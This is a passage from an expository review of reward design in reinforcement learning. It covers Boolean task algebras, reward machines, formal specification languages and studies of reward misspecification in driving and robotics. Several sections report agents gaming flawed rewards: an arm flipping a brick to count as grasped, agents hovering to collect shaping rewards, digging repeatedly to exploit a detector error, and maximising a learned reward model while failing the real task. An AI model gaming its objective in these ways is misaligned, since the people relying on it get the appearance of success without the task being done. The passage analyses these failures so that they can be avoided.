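Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, object that averaging also rewards the agent for ending in places that satisfy only one of the two tasks. Their method handles AND, OR and NOT exactly for tasks in which the agent must reach one of several goals.

An ordinary value function is not enough for this, because it reflects only the most profitable goal from where the agent stands, which is usually the nearest. If two tasks share a goal that is further away, neither value function may contain any information about it. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore train an extended value function Q(s, g, a), which gives the value of taking action a in situation s when the agent is heading for goal g. Ending up at a different goal brings a very large penalty, so the agent learns a route to every goal, including those the current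 task doesn't reward. The three operations are then

- OR: the larger of the two values
- AND: the smaller of the two values
- NOT: (value if every goal paid) + (value if no goal paid) − (value for this task)

The agent applies these to each goal separately and then heads for the goal with the highest result.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms with a goal in the centre of each. A step costs 0.1, and ending at a rewarded goal pays 2. The agent trained on two base tasks, reaching either of the top rooms and reaching either of the left rooms. The following values use these rewards, with −0.1 for ending at an unrewarded goal, and made-up distances for an agent standing in the top-right room:

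| Goal | Steps away | Top | Left | Top AND left | Neither top nor left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-right | 2 | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Top-left | 12 | 0.8 | 0.8 | **0.8** | −1.3 |
| Bottom-right | 10 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | **1.0** |
| Bottom-left | 20 | −2.1 | 0 | −2.1 | −2.1 |

For "top AND left", the agent walks past the nearby goal and goes to the top-left room. For "neither top nor left", it goes to the bottom-right room, which neither base task rewarded. From its two base tasks, the agent could solve all 16 tasks that AND, OR and NOT can define over the four goals. In a version with 40 goals, it needed 7 base tasks, while the earlier method, which handled only OR, needed 40. Each extended value function took more training than an ordinary one.

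The same approach worked in a simple video game with images as input. After learning to collect blue objects and to collect squares, the agent could collect blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both, without further training. Here a neural network estimated the values, so the results were no longer exact.

### What exactness requires

The proofs for the Boolean method assume that

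- all the tasks have the same situations, actions and final states
- every action has a certain outcome, and there is no discounting
- the tasks' rewards differ only in the final states
- each final state pays one of just two amounts, so that a goal is either wanted or unwanted.

The last assumption makes the tasks form a full Boolean algebra, in which all the usual laws of logic hold. The formulas for combining values are exact even without it.

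Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, show that under these assumptions the best route to a given goal is the same in every task, and only the reward on arrival changes. The agent therefore needs just two extended value functions, however many goals there are: one for a task in which every goal is rewarded and one for a task in which none is. To combine tasks, it works out which goals the formula includes, then copies the values for those goals from the first function and the values for all other goals from the second.

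Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested this in grids with 4, 8 and 16 goals, where it reached the best policy with less training than the original method. In the video game, both methods ended with similar returns, but the original needed more training in total because it had more functions to learn. The result also makes it seem less remarkable that an agent could solve 16 tasks after learning two. The tasks are the 16 possible subsets of four goals, and an agent that knows the way to every goal can solve any of them by heading for the best goal in the subset.

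The rules can fail when actions have random outcomes. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching either of two goals. One action leads in a single step to one goal or the other with equal probability, while a guaranteed route to either takes ten steps. The agent should take the one-step action, because both outcomes are rewarded. But the value for each goal heavily penalises arrival at the other, so the action has a very low value for both goals, and taking the larger of the two doesn't help. The agent therefore takes the ten-step route. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof proved that, in the worst case, every non-empty set of goals has a different best action. With 16 goals there are 65,535 such sets, so no small collection of stored policies can cover them all.

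How much this matters in practice depends on the environment. Nangue Tasse and colleagues repeated their four-room test with random slips, dense rewards and final states that differed between tasks, and most of the combined policies were optimal or nearly optimal. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof used 16 goals and replaced up to half of the agent's moves with random ones. The combined policies stayed close to the best possible return when slips were rare but fell below it when they were more frequent, and the original Boolean method fell further than the new one. They suspect that errors build up because the original method applies successive operations to imperfect values.

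None of these operations can express "first the coffee, then the office", since they only select where the agent should end up. Tasks whose steps must happen in order need a more expressive language, such as one for formal specifications.

### Bounds where no exact rule exists

Adamczyk and colleagues dropped most of the restrictions. Their tasks share the same environment and discount factor, but actions can have uncertain outcomes and rewards can differ everywhere. In this setting, applying the combining formula to the stored values generally gives only a bound on the best value for the combined task:

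| Combined reward | What the stored values imply |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum with positive weights | Best value is at most the weighted sum of the values |
| Larger of the rewards (OR) | Best value is at least the larger of the values |
| Smaller of the rewards (AND) | Best value is at most the smaller of the values |
| Negative of a reward (NOT) | Best value is at least the negative of the value |

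These are special cases of a general result that covers functions that are convex or concave and meet two further conditions, one on sums and discounting and the other on maxima. The stored values give a lower bound for convex functions and an upper bound for concave ones. If the outcome of every action is certain, the function doesn't have to be convex or concave.

The first row of the table explains the corridor mistake. The sum of 2 for corridor A was a correct upper bound, and the error was to treat it as the value itself. Adamczyk and colleagues also give a lower bound, found by subtracting a correction from the combined value. The correction is based on the gap, at each step, between the combined value and the reward plus the best combined value at the next step. For corridor A, the combined value is 2 at the junction but 1 at the end, where the agent has to choose. The correction is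 therefore 1, and the true value lies between 1 and 2. For B, the combined value is 1.6 at both points, so the correction is 0 and the true value is 1.6. An agent that compared the lower bounds would choose B, but the bounds don't prove that B is better, because the range for A includes values above 1.6.

Calculating the correction exactly can take as much work as learning the combined task from scratch, because the correction is itself the optimal value function of another task in the same environment. A faster estimate divides the largest one-step mismatch by 1−γ, which can make the bound very loose. Adamczyk and colleagues also give a limit on how much the agent can lose by acting on the stored values alone, and the loss is small when the two bounds are close together.

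The bounds can also speed up training. Adamczyk and colleagues first solved two tasks separately on a small grid: reaching rewarding squares on the left, and reaching rewarding squares on the bottom. They then trained an agent to reach either set, and either kept its estimates above the OR bound or penalised it when they fell below. Averaged over 50 runs, the agent learned faster than one trained without the bound. The test was easy, however, because the policy from either earlier task would already have solved the combined one.

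### What the guarantees cover

All of these results concern the combined reward as the designer wrote it. Nangue Tasse and colleagues hope that their approach will help overcome reward misspecification, because people can read a task written with AND, OR and NOT. Such a formula is easier to check than a list of weights, but it can still mean something other than what the reader intends. In the video game, "blue AND square" sends the agent to a single blue square. Someone who wanted one blue object and one square would get the wrong behaviour, even though it would be provably optimal for the formula as written.

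The rules also pass on any mistake in the primitives. Nouri and colleagues' early measure of "lift" rewarded an arm for hovering, and an exact rule would carry that flaw into every combination that used it. NOT can reward an agent for what a sensor fails to detect. If a contact sensor misses light touches, an agent told to avoid contact can touch the object lightly and still count as successful. But fixing and retraining a primitive also fixes it in every combination.

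The assumptions that make the rules exact also limit which tasks a designer can specify. In the Boolean method, the rewards given before a task ends have to be the same for all tasks. A designer can penalise fast arm movements in every task or in none, so they can't combine a "lift" task with a separate "move gently" task.

Successor features are more flexible here, because gentle movement can be a feature with its own weight. If the designer chooses the weights badly, they can change w and see new behaviour without more training. This works only for features the agent has been tracking. To penalise jerky movement that no existing feature measures, the designer has to add a feature such as arm speed, and the agent has to estimate it for every stored policy.

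## The view that the combination should be written as a formal specification

Some researchers propose that the designer describe the task in a formal language, whose statements have fixed meanings, and use software to turn the description into rewards. This is meant to cover tasks whose steps must happen in order, which AND, OR and NOT alone cannot express.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, point out that somebody always has to program an artificial agent's reward function. Learning algorithms usually treat this program as a black box that returns numbers. If the agent could see how the program divides a task into stages, it might learn faster.

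### A machine for fetching a cube

A reward machine is a finite-state machine, with a limited number of states and exactly one active at a time. At each step, a separate piece of code called the labelling function labels each event in a list as true or false. The machine's current state and these labels determine its next state and the reward.

For example, the task "fetch the cube, then place it in the tray, never touching the glass" needs three events: *held* (the gripper is holding the cube off the table), *tray* (the cube is in the tray) and *glass* (the arm is touching the glass).

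| Current state | Events | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | glass | Failed | 0 |
| Start | held, not glass | Fetched | 0 |
| Start | neither | Start | 0 |
| Fetched | glass | Failed | 0 |
| Fetched | tray, not glass | Done | 1 |
| Fetched | neither | Fetched | 0 |

The episode ends when the machine reaches Done or Failed. An arm that picks up the cube and puts it in the tray moves the machine from Start to Fetched to Done and receives a reward of 1. If the arm pushes the cube into the tray without lifting it, the machine stays in Start and the arm receives no reward.

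No reward based only on the current physical state can do the same job. Suppose two runs end with the arm lowering the cube into the tray in exactly the same way, but in one of them the arm brushed the glass five seconds earlier without moving it. Everything is now in the same position, so the reward must be the same for both runs, although only one completed the task. The designer could deduct points at the moment of contact, which needs no memory, but the arm might then touch the glass whenever the time saved outweighed the penalty. Ending the episode at the first touch would work, and the Failed state does this. The requirement to fetch the cube also needs memory, because a cube that the arm pushed into the tray can lie exactly where a carried one would.

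The policy needs this memory too. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) describes a robot that starts at (5, 0) and has to visit (5, 10), return to (5, 0) and then go to (10, 0). At (5, 0), the right direction depends on whether the robot has already been to (5, 10), which a policy can't determine from the robot's position alone.

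Reward machines can express sequences, loops, alternatives and prohibitions, but they can't count without limit. A machine can express the two-second hold by using one state for each of the forty steps. It can express a reward that depends on how many times the arm has ever visited some place only if the designer sets a maximum count.

### How the agent uses the machine

The agent observes the machine's state together with the physical state, a pair called a product state. The reward depends only on the current pair and what happens next, so ordinary learning algorithms work unmodified. But the agent has more situations to learn about. If the arm and cube can be in 1,000 arrangements, and the task is unfinished in two of the machine's states, there are 2,000 pairs to learn about before the task ends.

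Toro Icarte and colleagues make up for this by using each experience several times. The way the arm and cube move doesn't depend on the machine's state, so the software can calculate what the same movement would have earned in every other state. Suppose the arm accidentally pushes the cube into the tray before it has ever picked it up:

| Machine state before the push | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|
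| Start (what happened) | Start | 0 |
| Fetched (calculated) | Done | 1 |

The agent learns from both rows, so it begins learning how to finish the task before it has learned to start it. With Q-learning in a finite environment, this method still finds the best policy, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every situation.

The second row also shows a mistake in the machine. An arm that picks up the cube, drops it and then pushes it into the tray earns the full reward. If the designer wants the arm to carry the cube all the way, the machine needs another event for dropping it and a transition from Fetched back to Start.

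Toro Icarte and colleagues also use the machine's structure to shape rewards. They treat the machine as a small decision problem of its own and build a shaping potential from the value of each state. They also tried training a separate policy for each transition, which can be fast but is short-sighted. An agent that has to take coffee to an office will go to the nearest coffee machine even if another one would make the whole trip shorter.

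### Compiling a formula into rewards

Drawing a machine by hand becomes tedious as tasks grow. Jothimurugan and colleagues let the designer write a formula instead, in a language with four constructions:

- *achieve b*: reach a situation where condition b is true
- *φ ensuring b*: do task φ while keeping b true throughout
- *φ₁; φ₂*: do φ₁, then φ₂
- *φ₁ or φ₂*: do either task.

The cube task becomes "(achieve held; achieve tray) ensuring no contact with the glass". The tool, SPECTRL, first replaces each true-or-false condition with a score that is positive only when the condition is true. For example, the score for reaching a point can be 1 minus the distance to it, and the score for avoiding an obstacle can be the distance from it. AND takes the smaller of two scores, OR takes the larger, and *ensuring* takes the lowest score during the run.

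SPECTRL then builds a task monitor, which resembles a reward machine but can also store these scores. The reward for a completed run is the lowest stored score. If the arm scores 0.6 for grasping the cube, 0.4 for placing it and 0.1 for its closest approach to the glass, its reward is 0.1. Unlike a weighted sum, this reward rises only if the arm stays further from the glass.

An agent that never completed the task would learn nothing from this, so SPECTRL also gives partial credit. The score for an unfinished run is

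closeness to the next stage + 2C(d − D) + L

where d is the number of stages completed and D is the total number of stages. C is a limit on the size of the closeness score, and L is a number below the reward of any completed run. With two stages, C = 1 and L = 0, a run that never fetches the cube scores between −5 and −3, and one that fetches it but goes no further scores between −3 and −1. Hovering at an early stage can therefore never beat moving on to the next.

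This shaping keeps completed and unfinished runs in the right order, so it preserves the best policy when the outcome of every action is certain. When outcomes are random, the agent maximises its average score over runs, and changing the gaps between scores can change which policy has the best average. Jothimurugan and colleagues found that the shaping also worked well in random environments, but they have no guarantee that it preserves the best policy there.

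The compiler also determines things that the formula leaves open, such as which of two failed runs gets the higher reward. Suppose that in one run the arm touches the glass while carrying the cube and then puts the cube in the tray, while in another it avoids the glass but never gets the cube to the tray. Both runs fail the formula, but the first gets a reward of 0, because its lowest score is its distance from the glass, and the second gets a negative reward. If the arm can't find a way to avoid the glass and deliver the cube, training will favour touching the glass.

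Jothimurugan and colleagues tested SPECTRL on a simulated robot that had to visit up to five points in order while avoiding an obstacle. SPECTRL's success rate came close to 100% in every run on the five simpler tasks, and in four of five runs on the two longest. Another method used the formula's score directly as the reward but gave the policy no memory. It matched SPECTRL on some of the simpler tasks but did poorly on the three where the right action depended on which points the robot had already visited.

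### Tasks that can be done in any order

A formula that specifies a wrong or unnecessary order will impose that order exactly. If a designer writes "red cube; blue cube" when the order doesn't matter, the arm has to reach past a nearby blue cube to get the red one. Designers are tempted to make this mistake because a reward machine for a fixed order is small. Eight boxes can be collected in 40,320 orders, and an ordinary reward machine that allows all of them is very large.

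*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with coupled reward machines. The designer writes a compact machine with a counter for the remaining boxes, and software expands it. Each state of the expanded machine is labelled with the remaining subtasks, which lets the software merge states that differ only in how the agent got there. The software then splits each merged state into one state per remaining subtask. The agent is in all of these states at once, so while it walks towards one box, it can also learn about reaching the others.

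The agent needs only one policy for each subtask, so the number of policies grows in proportion to the number of boxes. It chooses the next subtask from which it has finished the whole task in the fewest steps. If its best is 10 steps after starting with box 2 and 12 after starting with box 1, it goes for box 2.

Levina and colleagues compared this method with earlier ones on grids with two to eight boxes, in an office where the agent had to deliver coffee to several rooms, and in a task where it had to touch moving balls. Coupled machines learned fastest in all three, over ten runs of each. The ordinary machines ran out of memory with more than five boxes. In the ball task, the order of the subtasks also affects how the agent should do each one, since it may have to slow down before touching one ball to be ready for the next. The researchers therefore made the reward for each subtask depend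 on the length of the whole episode. When they gave a fixed reward instead, the agent learned worse policies.

This removes much of the disadvantage of leaving the order open, but the designer still has to recognise that it should be open. The method also assumes that the agent always knows which events have occurred.

### Learning what the events mean

In a simulator, the labelling function can look up whether the gripper is holding the cube, but a real robot has to infer this from cameras and other sensors. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, train a neural network to recognise each event from a small set of labelled recordings. The designer can then write any reward machine that uses those events, and the agent calculates its own rewards while it practises.

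To make the rewards less sparse, the system learns two value functions for each event from the same recordings, one for making it true and one for making it false. It combines their values to estimate how close the agent is to the next transition, taking the minimum for AND and the maximum for OR. These estimates are inexact for the same reasons as other combinations of stored values, so the system uses them only for shaping. Li and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping formula because this worked better in practice, although it weakens the theoretical guarantee.

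They tested the system in a grid with coloured shapes, using 5,000 recordings of random movement, and on a simulated robot with two drawers and three boxes, using 350 recordings of a person controlling it. No recording showed the robot deliberately handling more than one box. These are some of the results, averaged over five training runs and scored with the true labels:

| Task | Best recording | Ground-Compose-Reinforce | Without shaping |
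|---|---|---|---|
| Visit red, green and blue triangles in order | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Repeat that sequence as often as possible | 3 | 5.36 | 4.68 |
| Visit all six objects in a set colour order | 1 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Hold up the red box as long as possible | 736 | 1,538 | 0 |
| Find the green box, opening a drawer if necessary, and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |

The robot also learned to pick up all three boxes in order, which nobody had shown it. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the rewards for each complete task directly. In the robot tasks, the agent learned to score highly on that network's predictions but earned almost nothing under the true labels. This is good evidence that learning separate events and combining them by fixed rules can give an agent fewer opportunities for reward hacking than learning the whole reward at once. But the labels in the recordings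 came from hand-written code and were always correct, which makes the test easier than many real cases.

### When the detector is wrong

A robot can behave wrongly under a correct specification if its detector is faulty. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mining robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. Some squares contain iron pyrite, which looks like gold, and at one of them the robot puts the chance of gold at 60%. If the software treats anything above 50% as true, the reward machine moves to the state for having gold, and the robot heads for the depot with worthless rock. Nothing later in the episode corrects the error, because each new state of the reward machine depends on the previous one.

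Tracking probabilities can also fail. If the software treats every dig as independent evidence, the probability it assigns to the robot having gold rises from 60% after one dig to 84% after two and 94% after three, even though digging again in the same square provides no new information. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) reports that a trained agent exploited this kind of error by digging repeatedly in the same square. Li and colleagues recommend training a model to estimate the machine's state directly from everything the robot has observed, so that it can learn that repeated errors are correlated.

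In their set-up, the agent receives correct rewards during training and only has to act under uncertainty. The risk is greater in Ground-Compose-Reinforce because the network that recognises events also determines the reward. If the network mistakes a shadow for a held cube, training will reward the arm for casting shadows.

Detection errors also matter when software has to learn the reward machine from experience. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* that most methods assume perfect detection, and that errors lead them to learn the wrong machine. Their method, Prob-IRM, gives less weight to uncertain recordings and looks for a simple machine that fits the rest. It learns a new machine when a run appears to contradict the current one. Agents trained this way did about as well as agents with hand-written machines,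 despite noisy labels. However, the method needs a reasonable estimate of each sensor's reliability.

### Machines written by language models

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the whole specification. GPT-4o takes a description and a picture of the task and produces the machine, the code that detects events, and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up the blue key". A second model, or a person in its place, criticises the draft over several rounds. The policy receives a numerical representation of the current instruction, so what it learns about picking up a blue key can help it pick up a red one.

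With these machines, agents solved three long tasks involving keys, doors and obstacles in a grid world, while the other methods in the main comparison made no progress. In a game similar to Minecraft, an agent learned to gather wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond. However, none of the competing methods received rewards for subgoals. The results therefore show that the model chose useful subgoals, but not that a machine expresses them better than weighted reward code, which language models can also write.

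People had to correct some of the machines. In one task, GPT-4o left out the possibility that the agent might drop a key after picking it up, the same omission as in the cube machine above. In another, the machine gave too few intermediate rewards. For the robot tasks, the machines rewarded the right events in the wrong amounts, and the arm learned to grasp an object without moving it to its destination. A person had to rescale the rewards, so the designer has to choose weights again once a machine rewards intermediate events.

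Creus Castanver and colleagues use two rules to try to limit the harm from badly chosen reward amounts. No loop through the machine may give a positive total reward, so if picking up a key adds 0.1, losing it must subtract at least 0.1. The final reward must be larger than any total the agent can collect without finishing. These rules prevent the agent from circling endlessly, but they don't prevent every detour to collect a subgoal's reward.

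### Whether people can check a specification

The most basic objection is that a specification, like a weighted sum, covers only what somebody thought to include. The cube machine protects the glass but not a vase beside it. Defenders reply that a formal specification at least makes the omission visible. Li, Klassen and colleagues argue that auditors could read a reward machine, simulate it and formally verify its logic before anyone uses it. For the cube machine, software could prove that no path leads to Done after the *glass* event occurs. The proof would not cover the vase, because the machine has no event for it, or show that the *glass* event is true whenever the arm touches the glass.

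Li and colleagues tested how reliably language models write these specifications. They asked two OpenAI models to turn English descriptions of four grid tasks into reward machines, with five attempts at each task, and checked the results by hand. GPT-4o got three of the tasks right every time. On the fourth, it got just one transition wrong in each attempt. The researchers' own solution to that task had 10 states and 18 transitions. The later model o3 made no mistakes in its 20 attempts, so current models would probably do well on tasks of this size.

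The evidence about people is weaker. Li and colleagues found the incorrect transitions, but they had already built correct machines for the same tasks. In the ARM-FM experiments, a person noticed the missing transition for a dropped key, but the researchers used another language model to judge the machines for 1,000 generated tasks. Neither study measured how often a designer or auditor would spot a single wrong transition without knowing the right answer, or how often people make such mistakes when they write the machines themselves.

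## The case that hand-made combinations carry the designer's mistakes

Critics argue that most hand-written weighted sums contain mistakes, and that the usual way of tuning them tends to hide the mistakes instead of removing them. Researchers know less about mistakes in formal specifications, and it is still unclear how often people make them.

Even a sum of two reward terms can go wrong. Suppose a designer gives a robot arm 0.1 for every step near a cube and 10 for placing the cube on a target, which ends the episode. An arm that hovers near the cube forever earns a discounted return of 0.1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor.

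| γ | Hovering forever | Placing the cube | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 5 | 10 | Place |
| 0.99 | 10 | 10 | No difference |
| 0.995 | 20 | 10 | Hover |

One might expect the answer to depend on how long the arm takes to place the cube. It doesn't, as long as the arm stays near the cube throughout. If placing takes n steps, the arm earns the same 0.1 per step during that time whatever it does next. It then either collects 10 or goes on hovering, and discounting shrinks both by the same factor:

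return from placing − return from hovering = γⁿ × (10 − 0.1/(1−γ))

Since γⁿ is always positive, n affects the size of the difference but not which choice is better.

The weights therefore work only if the arm's horizon, 1/(1−γ), is below 100 steps, an assumption the designer may never have noticed. A designer who raised γ from 0.98 to 0.995, say to handle a longer task, would make hovering the best policy without changing either weight.

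### When crashing beats staying parked

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for mistakes in published rewards. They reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them in detail, usually with help from their authors. They devised eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four has a problem, while failing one of the other four is only a warning.

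| Check | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward encourage a way of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same? | 13 of 19 used shaping, and none of the 8 of these studied in detail discussed a guarantee |
| Order of preference | Does the worse of two drives get the lower return? | 7 of 9 failed |
| Tolerance of risk | How often can the car crash before staying parked scores higher? | 9 of 9 allowed too many crashes |
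| Loopholes | Do trained agents behave badly in ways the reward encourages? | No disasters, one mild case |
| Missing attributes | Does the reward ignore an outcome that matters? | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the agent behaved well? | All 8 teams that described their process |
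| Incomplete description | Does the publication omit part of the reward, the discount factor, the step length or the conditions that end an episode? | 9 of 10 |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They could estimate both cars' scores under nine of the ten rewards, and the car that crashed scored higher under seven. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where crashing matters less. But Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka published another in 2019 for driving through a roundabout. It gave up to 5 points for every tenth of a second of driving and deducted 10 for a collision, so just over two tenths of a second of driving could make up for a crash. Knox and colleagues estimated that under this reward the car that crashed scored 601.5 and the parked car scored −50.

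The third check is stricter. Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a car to cross an intersection, with a reward of −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes four seconds and added up the rewards without discounting:

| Outcome | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely in 4 seconds | 20 × (−0.01) + 1 | 0.8 |
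| Crashes halfway | 10 × (−0.01) − 10 | −10.1 |
| Stays parked until the 20-second limit | 100 × (−0.01) | −1 |

This reward passes the second check, because crashing scores less than staying parked. To find out how much risk it allows, let p be the share of safe crossings at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1, so p = 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.83

The car therefore scores higher by driving as long as it crashes in fewer than about one crossing in six. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so that is about one collision every 110 metres. To lower the break-even point to one crash in a thousand crossings, the designers would have had to deduct about 1,800 for a collision instead of 10.

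Under all nine rewards, a car could crash more often than a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still score higher than a parked car. Under the strictest reward, it could crash about 2,000 times as often as such a driver, based on Knox and colleagues' rough estimate of the driver's crash rate.

Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties small. An agent that has barely learned to steer will crash often, and a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this, but they would use the small penalty only as a training aid and raise it to its true level as the agent improves. They also suggest choosing the true level by expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. A designer who uses figures like this still has to put a price on outcomes such as frightening a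 passenger, but other people can at least dispute that price.

### Rewards that suit one learner

All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had started with a weighted sum and changed it until the agent drove well. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) used a simple game called Hungry Thirsty to study how this practice affects rewards. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, that the agent spends without hunger.

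A reward function for this game is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by the task metric, summed over all of training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, and ranked the functions again. They compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

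The rankings barely agreed when the discount factor or learning rate changed. The correlation between rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07, and no change to either setting gave a correlation above 0.12. In a smaller test with 107 reward functions written by people, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it spent about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

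These results partly reflect how fast the agents learned, since the score covers all of training. Booth and colleagues also removed only the functions with one obvious flaw, so some of the rest may have described the wrong task. The results don't show that every reward is fragile, since for two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 functions was the plain task metric, which gives 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 when it is. But the results cast doubt on experiments that compare algorithms using a reward tuned with only one of them.

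### Thirty people and four numbers

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning design rewards for the same game. More than half were PhD students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose the four numbers, an algorithm and its settings, and anyone whose agent came in the top ten got a $10 bonus. Any of the available algorithms could have learned from the plain task metric, but 97% of the participants added shaping.

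To test the submitted rewards, the researchers calculated a near-optimal policy for each and checked whether it did as well on the task metric as the best policy for that metric. When food and water were close together, 83% of the rewards passed, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. The participants were supposed to design for every layout, so the other 53% of rewards did not encode the task.

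The researchers also looked for overfitting, which here means choosing a reward that suits one set-up over another that works better elsewhere. They studied the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts, retraining agents on every reward tried with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 participants (68%), an earlier reward clearly beat the final one with at least one algorithm.

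The threshold for "clearly" was fairly low, at 20,000 extra steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode, and each participant had three chances to cross it. But some gaps were much larger. One participant gave up a reward that scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms for a reward that scored 1,031. The 53% is probably the more reliable figure, because it comes from calculating what each reward favours and doesn't depend on how well a particular algorithm learned.

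### Grading steps that the learner adds up

Booth and colleagues traced most of the invalid rewards to one misunderstanding. When choosing the numbers, 83% of participants graded each condition by how good it was to be in. But the learner adds up the rewards, and the total depends on how long the agent can stay in a condition and what it has to go through to reach a better one.

One participant reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and worst to be both, and submitted these numbers:

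| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. As a rough calculation, suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the grid. On a lucky trip, the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty and earns 9 × 0.3 on the way. It then eats for about ten steps at 1 each, gets thirsty, and loses 9 × 1 walking back to the water. The trip earns about 3.7 in 28 steps. If the agent stays at the water for those 28 steps, hungry but not thirsty, it earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4.

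The designer had given the highest reward to the right condition, but the agent could never stay in it for long. The hovering arm has the same problem. A designer who compares single steps will see 10 as much more than 0.1, but 0.1 collected on each of two hundred steps adds up to 20.

Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate, and knowing this did not always prevent mistakes. One of them remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent might stay at the water to collect it. Yet that person's own reward function gave 0.5 for this condition, and it failed for this reason when food and water were far apart.

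### The arm that flipped the brick

A designer can think carefully about reward totals and still measure the wrong thing. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. To reward grasping, they checked whether the first brick was at least three centimetres above the table, reasoning that the arm must then be holding it.

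In one version, the software measured this height from the wrong point on the brick, which was the underside according to DeepMind (2020). The arm learned to turn the brick over, which raised the underside high enough to count as a grasp, and it collected the reward without picking the brick up. Changing the weight on grasping would not have fixed the test, because a flipped brick would still have counted as a held one.

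In another version, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it. Letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. The cause may differ from the hovering arm's, though the behaviour looks similar. In the reward that Popov and colleagues eventually published, the arm earns at least 0.25 per step for a lifted brick and 1 for a stacked one. With numbers like these, stacking is the better policy, and an arm that keeps holding the brick has not learned enough yet. More training might fix that, whereas more training at γ = 0.995 would only reinforce the hovering arm's behaviour.

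Popov and colleagues fixed these problems, and their trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. They also found that the arm could learn from the success signal alone, with no intermediate rewards, when they started episodes from points along the successful runs of an existing controller.

### Four kinds of mistake

It helps to sort these mistakes by what would repair them:

| Mistake | Example | Repair |
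|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Two tenths of a second of driving makes up for a crash | Change the weights |
| Wrong measurement | The software measures a brick's height from its underside | Measure something else |
| Missing term | A bicycle agent loses nothing for riding away from its goal | Add a term |
| Wrong time scale | An arm hovers at γ = 0.995 but not at γ = 0.98 | Change the discount factor, pay for progress only once, or change what ends an episode |

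These kinds of mistake overlap. Changing the weights can also stop the arm from hovering, at least until someone changes γ again. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) lists redundant terms as a separate common failure, but they can have the same effect as a wrong weight. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs, and so counts the damage to the car twice.

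Measurements can also fail less obviously than the one for the brick. Knox and colleagues considered rewarding a car for the fraction of the route it completes. A taxi that always stops halfway would then score the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though most passengers would prefer the second.

Designers who use trial and error mostly adjust weights, which is a poor way to deal with the middle two rows of the table. If Popov and colleagues had only lowered the reward for grasping, the arm might have stopped flipping the brick, but the software would still have had no proper test for a grasp. The mistake could have come back with a different arm or a longer training run.

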